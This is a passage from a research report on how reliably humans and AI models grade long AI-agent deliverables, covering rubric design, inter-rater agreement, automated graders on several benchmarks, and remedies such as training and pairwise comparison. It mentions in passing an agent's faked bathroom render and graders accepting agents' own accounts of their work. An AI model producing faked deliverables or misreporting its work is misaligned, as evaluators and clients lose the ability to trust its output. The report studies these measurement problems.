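The essay graders' correlations of 0.75 and 0.85 are far above the 0.34 typical of journal reviewers. Some of these studies covered a wide range of quality, which can raise correlations. Regehr's residents had one to six years of training, and the scrubbing study included both novices and experts. But a wide range doesn't guarantee high correlations. Diederich's essays also came from students of widely varying ability, and readers' grades had a median correlation of only 0.31.

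The essay graders were also more precise in absolute terms. The variance estimates for their grades imply that a typical grade was about 0.4 points from the average that many such graders would give. Reviewers for two Norwegian research funders, who also used a seven-point scale, were off by an average of 0.54 points at one funder and 1.00 at the other. This comparison is rough because the two groups may use their scales differently.

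Shared standards and narrow tasks are the most likely reasons. The essay graders had experience with the official exam and its scoring guidelines. Every student told a story from the same four pictures in 15 minutes, so a grader could compare 30 attempts at the same task. Peer reviewers usually get little training and may never see another paper on the same question. Example answers probably help too, because they show what a grade means in a particular case, but none of these studies isolates their effect.

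Graders of long work can agree more than peer reviewers do. Ekvall Hansson, Svensson and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement of Rubrics for Assessment of Scientific Writing*, had three graders score 37 master's theses on a ten-item rubric, and the ICC for the total score was 0.76. If this is the reliability of the three graders' average score, the figure for one grader would be about 0.51, still above the typical journal reviewer's.

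### Choices in designing a rubric

**Number of criteria.** More items do not necessarily make a checklist more reliable. In one study, lengthening a clinical checklist from 20 items to 40 did not significantly change how consistently graders used it. But combining scores from a few criteria can help. In one university course, the ICC for a single grader was 0.33 to 0.50 for separate criteria and 0.50 to 0.60 for their total. The gain is smaller when one impression, such as a good-looking render, influences the scores on every criterion.

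**Wording of levels.** Labels such as "excellent" and "adequate" leave each grader to decide what they mean. A rubric for the engagement ring could instead say that the prongs are even and smooth when the grader enlarges the model to a stated size. HEQCO (2020), an Ontario agency that advises on higher education, reports that three to five levels are most common. Rubrics often arrange these levels in a grid, with the same number of levels for every criterion, which may encourage graders to choose the same level for each one. In one study, restructuring a rubric to avoid the grid substantially reduced this threat to validity.

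A single reference deliverable doesn't show graders where the threshold for acceptable work lies. When graders must accept or reject work, the most useful additional examples would be one deliverable that barely passes and one that barely fails, with the reasons for each decision. Examples far from the threshold would mostly help with cases on which graders already agree.

The Marine Corps scored each task as the share of steps done correctly, which gives every step equal weight. On a ten-step resuscitation task, forgetting to record the time would lower the score as much as forgetting chest compressions. Giving important steps more weight reduces this problem, but a candidate can still offset a fatal mistake by doing well on other steps. Making some criteria compulsory prevents this, but it also leads to more false rejections. If a deliverable must pass five criteria, and each has an independent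 5 percent chance of being wrongly failed, graders will reject about 23 percent of acceptable work.

Evaluators can ask for the holistic grade before the criterion scores, as in the Chinese essay study, or after them, as in half of Regehr's gradings. Regehr's results suggest that scoring criteria first does little to improve an expert's overall judgment. They also suggest that evaluators who use a checklist should add an overall grade, because that grade captured information about the residents' skill that the checklist missed. When the two disagree, as when a deliverable passes every item but the grader would reject it, the rubric may be missing a criterion.

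### From 15-minute tasks to agent deliverables

The main difference between grading agent deliverables and grading clinical performance is how much of the work the grader sees. A surgeon who watches a 15-minute operation sees all of it, so a global rating draws on everything that happened. A grader who spends 11 minutes on a package of ten files may never open the one with the fault. The clinical studies support trusting experts to weigh what they have observed, but they don't show that experts reviewing a large deliverable will find the parts that matter.

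An evaluator could therefore give graders a short list of things to do before scoring, such as opening the 3D model, running the program and checking that totals match between files. The graders would then give a holistic grade rather than add up points. They could still decide how much each fault matters, but would be less likely to overlook the faked bathroom render. Nobody appears to have tested such a list on long agent tasks.

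Training graders is also harder to arrange. An exam board can choose examples for one essay question and use them to grade thousands of answers. The Remote Labor Index has 240 different projects and had six agents at its release, so each project had only about six agent deliverables to grade. Preparing examples and checklists for every project would take a lot of work for so few gradings. Training graders by type of work, with examples for 3D product models or financial spreadsheets, would be more practical, but the examples would fit each project less closely.

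The advice to add tasks and use a single grader doesn't transfer directly to agent work either. Graders of agent work disagree much more than the school and military graders did, and adding a task takes much longer. A school science task takes about 15 minutes of a student's time. Adding a project of the size used in the Remote Labor Index requires about 29 hours of professional work to produce the reference deliverable, while a second grading takes about 11 minutes. A second grader may therefore be worthwhile even if a second task would improve reliability more.

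*The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 12 graders from two veterinary schools watched recordings of the same 12 students at four stations. They scored each performance with a checklist and then a global scale, producing 576 gradings in each format. This design can show how much graders contribute to the error. Using it for agent tasks would take enough expert time but no recordings, because the deliverables are already files.

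Replacing long projects with many short ones would make adding tasks cheaper but might change what the benchmark measures. Shavelson and colleagues tested 186 students on two science topics in four ways: watching them do the experiment, reading their notebooks, giving them a computer simulation and asking short written questions. Scores from two different methods had an average correlation of only 0.42. Notebook scores were close to those from direct observation, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.84. This gives some support for grading an agent's finished work without watching the agent produce it. The short questions were a much poorer substitute for the experiment.

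## Criterion-by-criterion and automated grading of agent work

Many agent benchmarks now split each deliverable into dozens of criteria and have an AI model score them, because a single round of testing can require thousands of small judgments. On these criteria, automated graders agree with each other and with people far more often than experts agree about whole deliverables. The final scores can still be badly wrong, because small errors add up over a long rubric and because a grader that works well for one generation of agents may be too lenient with the next.

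### Agreement on single criteria

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks such as explaining how a program behaves, writing tests and reorganizing code. Engineers wrote each criterion as one yes-or-no check, for instance whether the agent deleted the old version of a function after moving it. Three models graded the same responses, and over 1,306 judgments their kappas with each other were 0.74 to 0.84. On 200 gradings that people also did, the models' kappas with the human graders were 0.78, 0.84 and 0.88. The researchers chose the model with the highest kappa as the benchmark's grader. Its 0.88 is slightly optimistic because they used the same 200 gradings to choose it from the three.

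Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, gave agents series of five connected assignments in professional roles. Their automated grader opens the submitted files and checks each item against an outcome that the task's author specified. It matched human labels on 96.9 percent of 732 items, which people had labeled independently before settling their disagreements.

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' grades of financial reports and found a kappa of 0.76 between the models. Agreement was high partly because the researchers revised or removed criteria on which graders disagreed, with a target kappa of 0.75. They also ran each model three times and compared the majority labels, which hides some of each model's inconsistency. No finance professional graded the reports independently.

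The lowest of these results comes from *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026), which had agents analyze microscope images from published biology studies. One cell biologist on the research team reviewed 20 of the analyses without seeing the model's grades. The biologist and the model agreed on 87 percent of the 922 items that both decided, with a kappa of 0.67.

| Benchmark | Who agreed with whom | Judgments | Raw agreement | Kappa |
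|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Atlas | Three models with each other | 1,306 | – | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| SWE Atlas | Three models with people | 200 | – | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| FinProBench | Four models with each other | – | 89.5% | 0.76 |
| Continual Learning Exam | One model with agreed human labels | 732 | 96.9% | – |
| BIABench | One model with one expert | 922 | 87% | 0.67 |

A dash marks a figure that the researchers did not report.

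Splitting a judgment into criteria doesn't produce agreement by itself. The developers in Trace2Eval and the psychiatrists who graded chatbot replies also used criteria, but they agreed much less. The difference may lie in how much each criterion leaves to the grader's judgment. Pan and colleagues found the highest agreement (0.87) on whether the agent understood its input, which includes facts such as whether an image is two- or three-dimensional. Agreement was lowest (0.47) on the choice and use of tools, where the model passed half of the items that the expert failed, often because it relied on the agent's own account of how it had chosen its settings.

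The 87 percent also leaves out items that either the model or the expert could not decide. The model tended to abstain where the work was worse. The expert failed 41 percent of the 163 items that the expert decided but the model did not, compared with 27 percent of the items in the main comparison. BIABench drops undecided items from the score, so these abstentions raise agents' scores.

### Rare failures and easy items

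Some BIABench criteria are critical, such as whether the agent measured the raw data instead of a contrast-enhanced copy. On these, the model and the expert agreed 97 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.52. The expert failed just eight of 221 critical items, and the model caught four of the eight. The published figures imply that it also wrongly failed about three others, so the two agreed on 214 items, compared with 213 if the model had passed every item.

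The 96.9 percent agreement in *Continual Learning Exam* is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the items people passed. It corresponds to a kappa of about 0.93 if they passed 70 percent, but only about 0.67 if they passed 95 percent.

Kappa can also be misleading when researchers pool many criteria. Some items are easy for every agent and others hard for every agent, and agreement on these doesn't show which deliverable is better. Suppose every deliverable passes the first five items on a rubric and fails the other five. A grader who knew only this pattern would have a kappa of 1 without looking at any of the work.

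BIABench contains items of this kind. The expert failed all 20 analyses for not including a gallery that compared different settings, and 17 of the 20 for not drafting a figure legend. Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the expert's and the model's total scores for each analysis. This is only moderate agreement about which analyses were better, but the totals covered a narrow range, which lowers a correlation.

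### Who writes the criteria

Gupta and Chandwani tested whether better criteria make automated graders more consistent. Models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI graded the same 92 attempts to turn a visual design into a working website. The average kappa between graders was 0.46 with eight criteria written by a model and 0.60 with four written by front-end engineers. The graders used a five-point scale, and this version of kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for yes-or-no items.

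The experiment changed both who wrote the criteria and how many there were, so it can't separate the two effects. Four broad criteria might be easier to apply consistently than eight narrow ones, whoever writes them. The result also looks less general across the separate pairs of graders than it does in the average.

| Pair of graders | Eight model-written criteria | Four expert-written criteria |
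|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Claude and GPT agreed with each other equally well under both rubrics. Nearly all the improvement in agreement came from Gemini's grades moving closer to theirs. An evaluator who used only Claude and GPT would have concluded that the new rubric made no difference.

Higher agreement between the models did not mean that they agreed with a person. One expert compared pairs of the finished websites and rated their quality. For individual attempts, the kappa between this expert and the automated graders was 0.08 for website quality and 0.06 for how the agent had worked. The expert and the models agreed that the Gemini agent was the weakest of the three overall. With only one expert, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models' errors and how much from one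 person's taste, since a second expert might have disagreed with the first almost as often.

### When every criterion must pass

A benchmark has to turn its criterion scores into one result. Some require every criterion to pass, because a client would not accept a financial model with one wrong total. Under this rule, small grading errors compound. If the errors are independent,

share of good work rejected = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

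Here *e* is the false failure rate on one criterion and *n* is the number of criteria. The table extends the earlier example of five criteria to longer rubrics and lower error rates.

| Criteria that must all pass | 5% error on each | 1% error on each | 0.5% error on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 27 | 75% | 24% | 13% |
| 134 | 99.9% | 74% | 49% |

These lengths are realistic. Questions about code in SWE Atlas have 10.5 criteria on average, and an answer must meet them all. An assignment in *Continual Learning Exam* has 26.9, and a full series of five has 134.4. An agent that fails one assignment can't attempt the rest, which then count as failures. If the grader wrongly failed 0.5 percent of criteria, a perfect agent with one attempt at each assignment would complete all five assignments in only about half of the series it started.

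The grader in that benchmark disagreed with the human labels on 3.1 percent of items, but some of those errors were presumably false passes. The benchmark's results also limit how high the false failure rate can be. In the one-attempt setting, the best agent passed 79 percent of first assignments, which have about 19 items each. If errors are independent and few bad submissions pass, the false failure rate on those assignments can't be much above 1 percent. Even at 1 percent, the grader would reject about a quarter of good submissions of average length.

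Zhao and colleagues checked agreement on 60 submissions that averaged 12 items each, less than half the usual number. They reported agreement only for individual items, although the benchmark's score depends on whole submissions. Errors may also cluster within submissions. For example, a grader that can't open a spreadsheet may wrongly fail six items in one submission and none in the next, which distorts the score less than one error in each of six submissions.

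The same rule protects well against very bad work. The automated grader in BIABench passed 27 percent of the items that the expert failed. If those errors were independent, a deliverable with one real failure would pass 27 percent of the time, and a deliverable with three would pass 2 percent of the time. Near misses are still hard to grade correctly, as they are for human graders.

Averaging the criteria, unlike requiring work to pass all of them, lets false passes and false failures offset each other. BIABench's grader made 68 false passes and 48 false failures, which largely canceled out and left the overall pass rate about two points too high. If the benchmark had required work to pass each of 27 criteria, the same grader's 7 percent false failure rate would have rejected about 86 percent of good work. Whether a grader is accurate enough therefore depends on how the benchmark combines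 its scores.

### An automated grader for the Remote Labor Index

Automated graders can also give holistic grades. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index. It is an agent that opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center tuned a single threshold so that the grader's acceptance rate matched human graders' rate of 3.3 percent for four earlier agents, then applied the same grader to two newer models.

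| Agent | Human graders | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At these rates, the automated grader accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables and the human graders accepted 15. Even if all 15 were among the 43, the automated grader accepted 28 of the 225 that people rejected, or 12 percent. For Opus 4.8, the corresponding minimum is 25 out of 220, or 11 percent. For the earlier agents, the false acceptance rate can't have been much above 3 percent, because the grader accepted only about 3 percent of all their work. If the human verdicts are right, the false acceptance rate rose nearly fourfold or more, although nobody had changed the grader.

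The Center's explanation is that an automated grader has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. Checking a 3D project requires operating professional software, which current agents do poorly. For example, a grader that can't inspect the 3D model behind GPT-5.5's bathroom render will judge only the rendered image.

The critic agent that checked the newer models' work may be another cause. Deliverables that have passed one AI check may be unusually likely to pass another, regardless of what a client would think of them. The Center did not test this.

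### Why repeatability and correct ranking are not enough

Automated graders are highly repeatable. In SWE Atlas, one model graded 30 responses five times and gave the same answer every time on 99.2 percent of items. The grader in *Continual Learning Exam* gave identical labels in three runs on 553 of 556 items. This removes most of the variation within a single grader, which is an advantage over people. But repeatability doesn't show that the grades are correct, since a program that accepted every deliverable would also be perfectly repeatable.

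Ranking is a stronger test, and the automated grader for the Remote Labor Index did well on it, with a correlation of 0.90 between its ranking and the human one. But tripling every score wouldn't change the ranking, so the ranking can't reveal that the scores are three times too high. The Center therefore considers the grader useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how much work agents can do.

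Automated grading can also overstate progress between agents. Between the earlier agents and Opus 4.8, the human acceptance rate rose by 5 points, while the automated rate rose by almost 16. A new agent could succeed no more often than the earlier ones but produce failures that look better. If the grader accepted 12 percent of those failures, the agent's automated score would be between 12 and 15 percent, and it would appear to have improved at least fourfold.

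Switching from one automated grader to another can change agents' scores even when both graders' agreement with an expert is almost equally high. Pan and colleagues tested three models as graders, and all had a kappa of 0.66 to 0.67 with the expert. Opus 5 was the most lenient and passed 33 percent of the items that the expert failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strictest and failed 10 percent of the items that the expert passed.

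Rubric-based graders may also become less accurate as agents change. Raghavendra and colleagues compared their graders with people on work by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, then used the chosen grader on newer models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Polish alone should sway a grader less on a narrow criterion such as "the old function is gone" than on an overall verdict, but the published human comparison doesn't cover the newer models' work.

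### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval that compares two deliverables and picks the better one. It agreed with human experts 65.7 percent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time. The 5-point gap understates the difference, because 51 to 56 percent agreement would occur by chance, as calculated earlier. After correcting for chance, the automated grader's agreement with experts is 0.22 to 0.30, a quarter to a third lower than the 0.34 to 0.40 between experts.

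The grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because these deliverables were closer in quality to the professional's and so harder to compare. Another possible reason is that a model may favor work that resembles its own. Gupta and Chandwani found a pattern consistent with this in their other set of tasks, making teaching videos from code. Human experts preferred the Gemini agent's videos in 34 percent of comparisons, while the automated grader, also a Gemini model, preferred them in 48 percent. The researchers suspect instead that the grader gave too much weight to polish. Grading the same videos with another company's model would help to separate these explanations.

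An automated grader can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, although people often treat agreement between humans as the upper limit. Two experts disagree whenever one of them makes a mistake that the other doesn't. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and experts make independent errors. If two experts agree 70.8 percent of the time, then each is right about 82 percent of the time, and a perfect grader would agree with either of them at that same rate.

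On the same assumptions, GDPval's grader is correct about 74 percent of the time, so it trails an individual expert by 8 points instead of 5. This calculation is illustrative, because GDPval's graders could call ties and some comparisons may have no right answer. A grader could also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being accurate, for example if experts share a bias toward attractive formatting and the grader rewards it.

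### What criteria leave out

Criteria can catch faults that automatic tests miss. On the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, every model passed the tests 60 to 80 percent of the time. Pass rates on the required criteria were roughly 15 to 40 points lower, partly because agents left old code in place or did only part of the restructuring. Engineers had anticipated these faults and could describe them in a sentence.

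BIABench shows that a detailed rubric can give high scores to analyses with inaccurate results. The benchmark scores each analysis twice, once with a rubric for how the agent worked and once by comparing its results with the published study. Across the 20 analyses an expert reviewed, the expert's rubric scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the accuracy of the results. Five analyses whose results scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 received rubric scores of 0.74 to 0.82.

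The sample is small, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.48 to 0.31. Pan and colleagues designed the rubric to be independent of the final result, so it didn't fail at its purpose. They tried giving more weight to the important criteria, but even the critical items alone had a correlation of only 0.08 with accuracy. If the task had no published answer to compare with, those five analyses would have looked competent.

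A rubric can also require things that good professionals leave out. Wang and colleagues scored real reports by finance professionals against criteria drawn from other reports of the same type. The professionals averaged 73.7 out of 100, and the three AI agents averaged about 70. The professionals' reports scored highest on only eight of 20 tasks. The agents may have been nearly as good, or the criteria may have rewarded coverage of the usual topics, which agents do well, and missed the judgment that makes a particular report useful. Without independent verdicts from practitioners, the scores fit both explanations.

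Removing the criteria that graders disagree on, the usual way to make a rubric more reliable, can add to this problem. Suppose a rubric for the engagement ring has ten criteria. Graders agree 95 percent of the time on eight of them, such as whether the renders show both colors of gold, and 65 percent of the time on the other two, whether the prongs look professionally made and whether the proportions suit the new stone. Average agreement is 89 percent. Removing those two raises it to 95 percent but allows a ring with crude prongs to get full marks.

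## Procedures that reduce grading error and what they cost

No single procedure deals with every cause of grading error. Averaging several people's grades reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but not of mistakes the graders share. Training and statistical adjustment mostly address differences in how strictly people grade. Most of the evidence comes from schools, medicine and grant review, since hardly anyone has tested these procedures on long agent tasks.

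### More independent graders

Having more people grade each deliverable reduces any error that varies from one grader to the next, whether it comes from severity, taste or a missed fault. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average grade:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of graders and ρ is the ICC for a single grader. With an ICC of 0.25, which is typical of grant review, three graders give a reliability of 0.75/1.50 = 0.50, and twelve give 3/3.75 = 0.80. Going from one grader to three adds 0.25, and the next nine graders add only 0.30. If clearer instructions raised the single-grader ICC to 0.50, four graders would reach 0.80.

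Few organizations use panels as large as the formula requires. At Norway's Foundation Dam, the average of three reviewers' scores for a grant proposal had a reliability of 0.33 in 2017 and 0.43 in 2018 (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*). Reaching 0.80 would have taken about 24 reviewers per proposal in 2017 and 16 in 2018.

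Averaging experts' grades improves reliability only if the individual grades already carry some information about the quality of the work. When Yao and colleagues averaged their two experts' grades of biomedical analyses, the estimated intraclass correlation (ICC) fell from −0.15 to −0.36, roughly as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for a negative starting value.

How reliable grades need to be depends on how they are used. An evaluator who tells a client whether one deliverable is good needs each grade to be reliable. Numerical grades can be much noisier if they are only used to compute an agent's average over 100 tasks, because independent errors mostly cancel out. But errors in accept-or-reject verdicts bias the average even when they are independent.

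### Training with example deliverables

Training is meant to reduce differences in graders' severity and in how they read the scale. In the most common form, frame-of-reference training, graders score example works, compare their scores with agreed ones and discuss the differences. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, concluded that this form of training makes ratings more accurate.

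Results from clinical examinations are less encouraging. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies. Some reported modest gains in reliability or accuracy, others found little change, and in a few the examiners became stricter. Where training helped, it seemed to help most with borderline performances, where accept-or-reject verdicts are least reliable.

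*Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the better-documented successes. The researchers randomly assigned 36 physical therapists either to two 90-minute training sessions or to studying the rubric alone. The therapists scored videos of a student testing a patient's hip strength, and the researchers measured agreement with the correct scores.

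| Average kappa with the correct scores | Before | Just after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained graders | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Graders who studied alone | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Trained, low accuracy at the start | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Studied alone, low accuracy at the start | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Trained, high accuracy at the start | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Training helped only the graders who had started out inaccurate. The scores just after training came from new videos, so the therapists could apply what they had learned to new performances of the same task, but nobody tested them on a second task. The one-month result is weaker evidence because the trained group had already discussed two of the three videos.

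*Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) reported a larger effect from an 11-minute video that explained what counts as a minor, moderate or major weakness and let viewers practice on short summaries of proposals. Among 75 public health professors, those who watched it chose the correct score 74 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the others, and their ICC was 0.89 instead of 0.61. They were scored on matching four one-sentence descriptions, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, to points on the official scale. The trial didn't test whether they could apply what they learned to a full proposal.

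Several other trials of rater training found no clear benefit. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* reports a trial that randomized 47 surgeons and found no significant effect on the reliability or validity of surgical assessments. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a trial of 44 surgeons in which accuracy was 88 percent with long training and 80 percent with short training. The difference was not significant, but the trial may have been too small to detect it.

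Telling graders how strict they are does not seem to be enough either. Hesselberg and colleagues sent 19 grant reviewers personal reports comparing their scores with the committee's, and sent 22 others only general information. The average gap between two reviewers' scores fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points out of ten in the first group and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the second. The difference between the groups was not significant. The personal reports also showed how often reviewers had called proposals ineligible and how often they agreed with colleagues, and advised those who had ruled out many proposals to reconsider. But the reports contained no guidance on how to interpret a proposal or weigh the criteria.

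Agreement can also stay low after training when the work is long. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, 19 German physicians trained to check medical experts' reports and then agreed on the overall verdict 47 percent of the time on average, with a reliability of 0.39. There was no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

The gains from training may also fade. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a trial at the *British Medical Journal* found that a self-taught course improved reviews, but the effect did not appear to last. An evaluator who grades agents all year would probably need to repeat the training. Each three-hour session for ten graders would take 30 grader-hours, plus the work of preparing examples. Those hours may be better spent on practice grading with feedback than on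 instruction. In an experiment that tested the parts of such training separately, practice with feedback made ratings more accurate, while instruction raised agreement without improving accuracy any further.

### Turning comparisons into a scale

Asking which of two deliverables is better removes severity altogether, because a strict grader who dislikes both still has to pick one. To turn many such choices into scores, researchers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each work a score, and the probability that work A beats work B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

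probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two works with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. A computer finds the scores that make the graders' choices most probable. Works that nobody compared directly still get comparable scores through their shared opponents. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2 and should win 88 percent of the time.

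In comparative judgement, graders need to compare only a fraction of the possible pairs, which number 4,950 for 100 works. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalyzed 101 datasets and concluded that about ten comparisons per work are generally enough. They also summarize a 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues of 49 sets of comparisons from education, in which reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per work and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Each comparison counts for both works in it, so 100 works need 500 to 700 comparisons for 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90.

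A comparison took 17.4 minutes on the Remote Labor Index, so 500 to 700 comparisons would take 145 to 203 hours, whereas grading 100 deliverables once at 11.4 minutes each takes 19 hours. Comparing deliverables from different tasks also makes little sense, because there is no clear way to judge whether a ring is better than a floor plan. On an agent benchmark, graders would normally compare two agents' deliverables for the same task, and the model would then score agents instead of individual deliverables.

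Software can reduce the number of comparisons needed by pairing works that look close in quality so far, but this makes the results seem more reliable than they are. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) simulated the procedure and found reliabilities above 0.8 even with random data. This is probably because works that win early by luck are then compared mostly with other early winners, so later comparisons rarely test whether they belong near the top. In a later experiment with English school essays, adaptive pairing gave a reported reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after a correction based on a subset in which graders compared every essay with every other. Ordinary pairing gave a reliability of 0.72, but its scores correlated slightly better with other measures of the students' ability.

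Graders with different standards can also inflate the usual reliability figure, according to *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*. A safer check is to split the graders at random into two groups, calculate separate scores from each group's choices and correlate the two sets of scores. This underestimates reliability because each set uses only half the data. The Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 approximately corrects for this, raising a correlation of 0.67 to 0.80.

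A ranking can't show whether any of the work is acceptable. If every agent fails a task, one of them still comes first. Adding 10 to every Bradley-Terry score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so no particular score means that work is good enough. An evaluator can set a threshold by including work already known to pass or fail, ideally one example that barely passes and one that barely fails, and seeing which agents score above them. A good professional's version isn't a substitute, because work can lose to it and still be acceptable, as often happened on GDPval. Making borderline examples for every task takes extra work, so pairwise comparison is more suitable for finding out which agent is better than for measuring how much work agents can do.

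### Structured judgment before an overall verdict

Graders may form an early impression and then interpret everything else to fit it. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony designed the mediating assessments protocol to limit this in business decisions (*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019). Decision makers first choose a handful of qualities that matter, then rate each one separately, using only the evidence about that quality. When a board is deciding, its members rate each quality individually before discussing the ratings as a group. They discuss the decision as a whole only when all the ratings are on display.

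The final verdict is still holistic, with no formula or fixed weights, although the decision makers check any make-or-break quality first. For the engagement ring, a grader might rate the stone's shape, the metal's finish, the match between the renders and the 3D model, and the usability of the files, and then decide whether a client would accept it.

The idea goes back to Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers' overall impressions had predicted recruits' success poorly, so he had them score six traits separately. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than those impressions. An intuitive judgment made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

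There is little direct evidence for the protocol. A venture capital firm that adopted it reported saving time and making several better investments, but Kahneman and his coauthors acknowledge that "quantitative effects will take years to assess". They rely on dozens of studies showing that structured job interviews lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones. Extending that finding to the grading of code or 3D models is an inference.

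Some experiments come closer to grading expert work. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, had people rate conference talks either once overall or on five criteria. Ratings based on the five criteria were more reliable in four of six sessions, significantly so in three. Poster ratings showed a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't significant. However, the study compares one rating with a combination of five, and combining ratings reduces random error by itself. It doesn't test whether raters give a better overall verdict after rating each criterion separately.

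*Structured peer review* reports a pilot in which 23 Elsevier journals asked reviewers to answer nine set questions as well as give a recommendation. Pairs of reviewers agreed on the recommendation 41 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent under the journals' ordinary process. The pilot had no randomized control group, so something other than the questions may have raised agreement. In the most direct test from performance assessment, a study by Regehr, surgeons' global ratings were only slightly more consistent when they filled in a checklist first.

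Replacing the final intuitive judgment with a rule for combining scores may also reduce error. Neumann and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that combining information by a rule, instead of in one's head, can improve predictions of people's performance by 50 percent. But checking a rule's weights requires data on outcomes, and evaluators rarely learn whether a client used an agent's work. Graders may also resist a rule. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) found that people preferred giving holistic ratings of colleges and job applicants even though separate ratings did better statistically.

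Rating each quality separately probably adds only a few minutes to each grading. It doesn't change how harshly graders score, and it doesn't help if the chosen qualities don't cover the fault that matters.

### Discussion and adjudication

Discussion can correct a mistake when one grader has seen something another missed. But if graders talk from the start, nobody can tell afterwards what each would have decided alone. Recording independent grades before the discussion preserves this information and adds almost no work.

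Suppose two graders each judge 90 percent of deliverables correctly and make independent errors. They are both right on 81 percent, both wrong on 1 percent, and disagree on the other 18 percent. They then discuss each disagreement until they reach a shared verdict. If the more stubborn grader always wins and is right half the time, the shared verdicts are right on 81 + 9 = 90 percent of deliverables. Discussion has raised agreement from 82 to 100 percent without improving accuracy. If the graders instead settle disputes on the facts and get five out of six right, accuracy rises to 96 percent. Agreement after discussion is 100 percent in both cases, so it can't show how reliable the verdicts are. To measure that reliability, an evaluator needs a second panel that discusses the same work separately, as NeurIPS had.

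Discussion can change results a great deal, and it may not be clear whether the new results are better. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funder that brought patients and other stakeholders into its second phase of review. Reviewers' scores seemed to converge after discussion, but only 13 of the final top 25 proposals had been in the top 25 after the first phase.

Adjudication, in which a third person decides only the deliverables the first two graders disagree on, takes less work than discussing every deliverable. If the third grader works independently, without seeing the earlier verdicts, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, which is right 97.2 percent of the time in the example. Only 18 percent of deliverables need the third grade, so the average is 2.18 grades per deliverable instead of 3. A third grader who reads the others' reasons may find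 facts faster but may also be swayed by them. Adjudication doesn't correct mistakes that the first two graders both made, and these become more common when graders share a bias.

Disputes between graders can also help improve the instructions. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had two experts independently label the sources that AI models cited in news answers. They calculated agreement from these labels before a senior expert settled the differences. When experts kept disagreeing about a rule, the team rewrote it. Two experts who had not helped write the rules then labeled about 150 new items and reached an alpha of 0.83 for the type of source. New items matter because a team that revises its rules until agreement looks good on one set of work can't use that set to test them. Classifying a source is a much narrower task than judging a whole deliverable,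 so the 0.83 figure is unlikely to hold for deliverables.

### Adjusting for severity

An evaluator can measure how strict each grader is and correct for it afterwards, but only if the graders' assignments overlap. If Ana grades only rings and Ben grades only floor plans, a low acceptance rate from Ana could mean that she is strict or that the rings are bad. If they both grade some of the same deliverables, comparing their verdicts on those shows who is stricter. Not every pair of graders has to overlap. If Ana shares deliverables with Ben, and Ben with Carla, the evaluator can compare Ana with Carla through Ben.

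The many-facet Rasch model estimates everything at once. It extends a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for school tests:

log odds of acceptance = agent's ability − task's difficulty − grader's severity

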